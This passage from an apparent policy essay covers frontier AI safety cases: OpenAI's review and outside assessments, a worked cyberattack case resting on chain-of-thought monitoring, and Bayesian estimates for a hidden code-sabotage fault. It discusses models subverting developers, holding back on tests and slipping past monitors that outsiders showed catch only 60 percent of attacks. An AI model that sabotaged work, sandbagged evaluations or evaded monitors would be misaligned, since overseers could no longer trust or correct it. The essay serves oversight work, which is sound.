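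OpenAI also wants another team member to look for weaknesses in each case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Staff also need a plan for pausing training if a new problem might invalidate the case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissent and review should catch careless reasoning, but they offer less protection against a shared wish to finish the run, because the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI.

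By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
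- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence from an internal signal belongs under the last claim, and two of the other claims depend on that claim. Seeing no subversion in tests or internal use would be weaker evidence if monitors could not detect the reasoning behind it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged. Transluce will receive safety-case documents and has six weeks for its first assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

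### A file for a frontier model

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code of Practice wants to place a new model with systemic risk on the EU market in 2027.

| Duty | Claim to be shown | Main evidence | What an internal signal adds | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | The documents describe the version on sale | Test results with version numbers | Nothing | Proof of which parameters are in use |
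| Acceptable systemic risk (Measure 7.2) | The model will not carry out a destructive cyberattack for a customer | Simulated attacks on the version with the fewest safeguards | Support for the claim that a monitor would catch an attempt | Attempts by outside evaluators |
| Rigorous evaluation (Appendix 3) | Low scores reflect a lack of ability | Serious efforts to raise the scores | Signs that the model recognised the test or held back | Raw traces, including those of failed runs |
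| Working safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | The monitor catches a stated share of attacks | Staged attacks and ordinary traffic | The monitor reads the signal, so it is part of the safeguard | Detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of attack |
| Updates to the Model Report (Measures 7.5 and 7.6) | The chain of thought still reveals what the monitor looks for | The same monitorability tests on each new version | The tests measure the signal itself | Results from before and after each stage of training |
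| Incident reports (Commitment 9) | Staff can find the cause and report on time | Logs that the model cannot alter | Leads on why the model acted | A timed drill |

The developer can reuse part of this work in the United States. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the AI Act.

The claim about cyberattacks needs a safety case, and Schulz offers a structure for one. The developer shows that the model cannot cause the harm without its chain of thought, and that a monitor catches the dangerous reasoning when the model uses its chain of thought. The chain of thought only has to reveal the reasoning that the harm requires.

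For the invented model, the top claim is that it will not carry out a destructive attack on critical infrastructure in the six months after release. The developer supports this with four smaller claims:

- The model cannot complete such an attack with its chain of thought switched off. It completed none of 150 simulated attacks.
- With the chain of thought switched on, a monitor flags an attempt before any damage occurs. It flagged 180 of 200 staged attempts.
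- Staff stop a flagged session in time. They did so in drills at night and at weekends.
- The version on sale is the version the developer tested. The parameters match.

Outside evaluators then write 40 attempts of their own, and the monitor flags only 24. The developer can no longer claim a 90 percent detection rate against attackers it has not anticipated. A better estimate is 60 percent, so the developer has to add a safeguard or restrict who can use the model. The evaluators also point out that the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 2 percent, even though none of the 150 attacks succeeded.

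If a later version can complete attacks with its chain of thought switched off, improving the chain-of-thought monitor will not repair the argument. This could well happen, because GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and that the first limit depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to set common benchmarks partly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity might help decide when a developer has to prove that its monitoring works, but it does not test the monitoring itself.

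Monitoring activations might catch some of what the chain of thought leaves out. OpenAI runs classifiers on activations at every token a model generates and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this uses computing power equal to an estimated 20 percent of that being monitored. In the safety case, these classifiers would support the claim that suspicious sessions get a closer look, which is much easier to defend than a claim that the classifiers can identify what the model intended.

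A company's use of such a system does not prove that it works. Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use had a commercial basis in production, but that the assurance they provided varied substantially.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault, such as sabotaging code whenever a certain customer's name appears. The developer's test detects the fault 80 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it is absent. The test finds nothing.

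Out of 1,000 models in this position, 100 would have the fault, and the test would wrongly clear 20 of them. It would also clear 855 of the 900 sound models. The chance that a cleared model has the fault would therefore be 20 in 875, or about 2.3 percent, down from 10 percent before the test. If the test actually detects only 40 percent of faults, it would clear 60 faulty models, and the chance would fall only to 60 in 915, or about 6.6 percent.

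A second clean test can help a lot or not at all. All the tests in this table have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Evidence | Chance that the model has the fault |
|---|---|
| No test | 10% |
| One clean test that detects 80% of faults | 2.3% |
| One clean test that detects 40% of faults | 6.6% |
| Two independent clean tests that each detect 80% | 0.5% |
| Two clean tests, where the second misses 9 in 10 of the faults that the first missed | 2.2% |
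| Two clean tests, where the second misses every fault that the first missed | 2.4% |

In the last row, the chance is slightly higher than after one test because a faulty model that passed the first test always passes the second, while a sound model has another 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms also coincide, the chance stays at 2.3 percent.

A developer can measure how much two tests' misses overlap by running both on the same staged faults. Suppose the first test misses 40 of 200 faults and the second detects 80 percent overall. If the tests are independent, the second should miss about 8 of those 40. If it misses 36, it adds almost nothing to the first. Reviewers should ask how many faults both tests missed whenever a provider presents two tests as separate evidence.

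Doubt about the detection rate also weakens the evidence from a second test. Suppose the reviewers think the true rate is equally likely to be 80 or 40 percent, and is the same for both tests. Two clean results then leave a chance of about 2.4 percent, even if the tests are otherwise independent. One clean result from a test with a known rate of 80 percent would have lowered the chance about as much.

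The result also depends on the starting figure. Reviewers who begin at 30 percent instead of 10 are still at 8.3 percent after one clean test with an 80 percent detection rate. Barrett and colleagues chose not to give such numbers in their review because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also describes credible figures as very difficult to obtain, and recommends that people outside the company search for defeaters. A provider that wrote "0.5 percent" in its Model Report would be claiming a precision it does not have. The calculation is more useful for deciding which test to run next and for showing how much the result depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

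### How a file goes wrong

| What is wrong | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation changes with the analyst's settings | The file contains a single analysis and no reason for its settings | The same analysis with other defensible settings |
| A monitor faced only designed cases | The team that built the monitor also wrote its tests | Attempts by outsiders and the monitor's record on real incidents |
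| The provider filed a summary as if it were the raw trace | The text is tidy, with no false starts or changes of mind | The original record, and who or what wrote the summary |
| The provider has updated the model since the tests | The test reports and the product have different versions or dates | A sample of the tests, rerun on the version in use |
| Two tests share their blind spots | Both use the same model, data or chain of thought | The number of staged faults that both missed |
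| The claim is broader than the evidence | Key terms such as "safe" or "internal use" have no definition | A narrower claim |

An analyst's honest choices can change an explanation, for example the choice to measure the model's success in probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them. If the provider has filed only one version, the reviewer should ask for the other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and this risk applies to the table above too.

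Designed test cases can include only failures that someone thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A provider whose monitor has never been tested in real use should call its detection rate provisional and set a date to measure it again.

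Outsiders also can't confirm which system was inspected or whether a transcript is complete, as Tang observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where each component has a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. A developer could compute a hash for every raw trace on saving it and deposit the hashes with the AI Office. A reviewer could then detect later changes, but not anything that was missing from the start.

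Evidence also goes out of date. Barrett and colleagues want developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid and to state what behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are working to give their models many of the abilities that the case assumes they lack. If the model's developer replaces the screener's language model in March, the result of 5 in 300 will describe a version no longer in use. The company can rerun its 300 pairs of CVs overnight, so that evidence is more likely to stay current than an analysis of activations, which might take weeks to redo even if the company could get access to them.

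A system can be safe even if its evidence file is faulty. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. A regulator might reach the same view of a Model Report. But signatories of the Code have committed to justifying their conclusion in detail, so a provider that is right about its model still has to fix a flawed justification.
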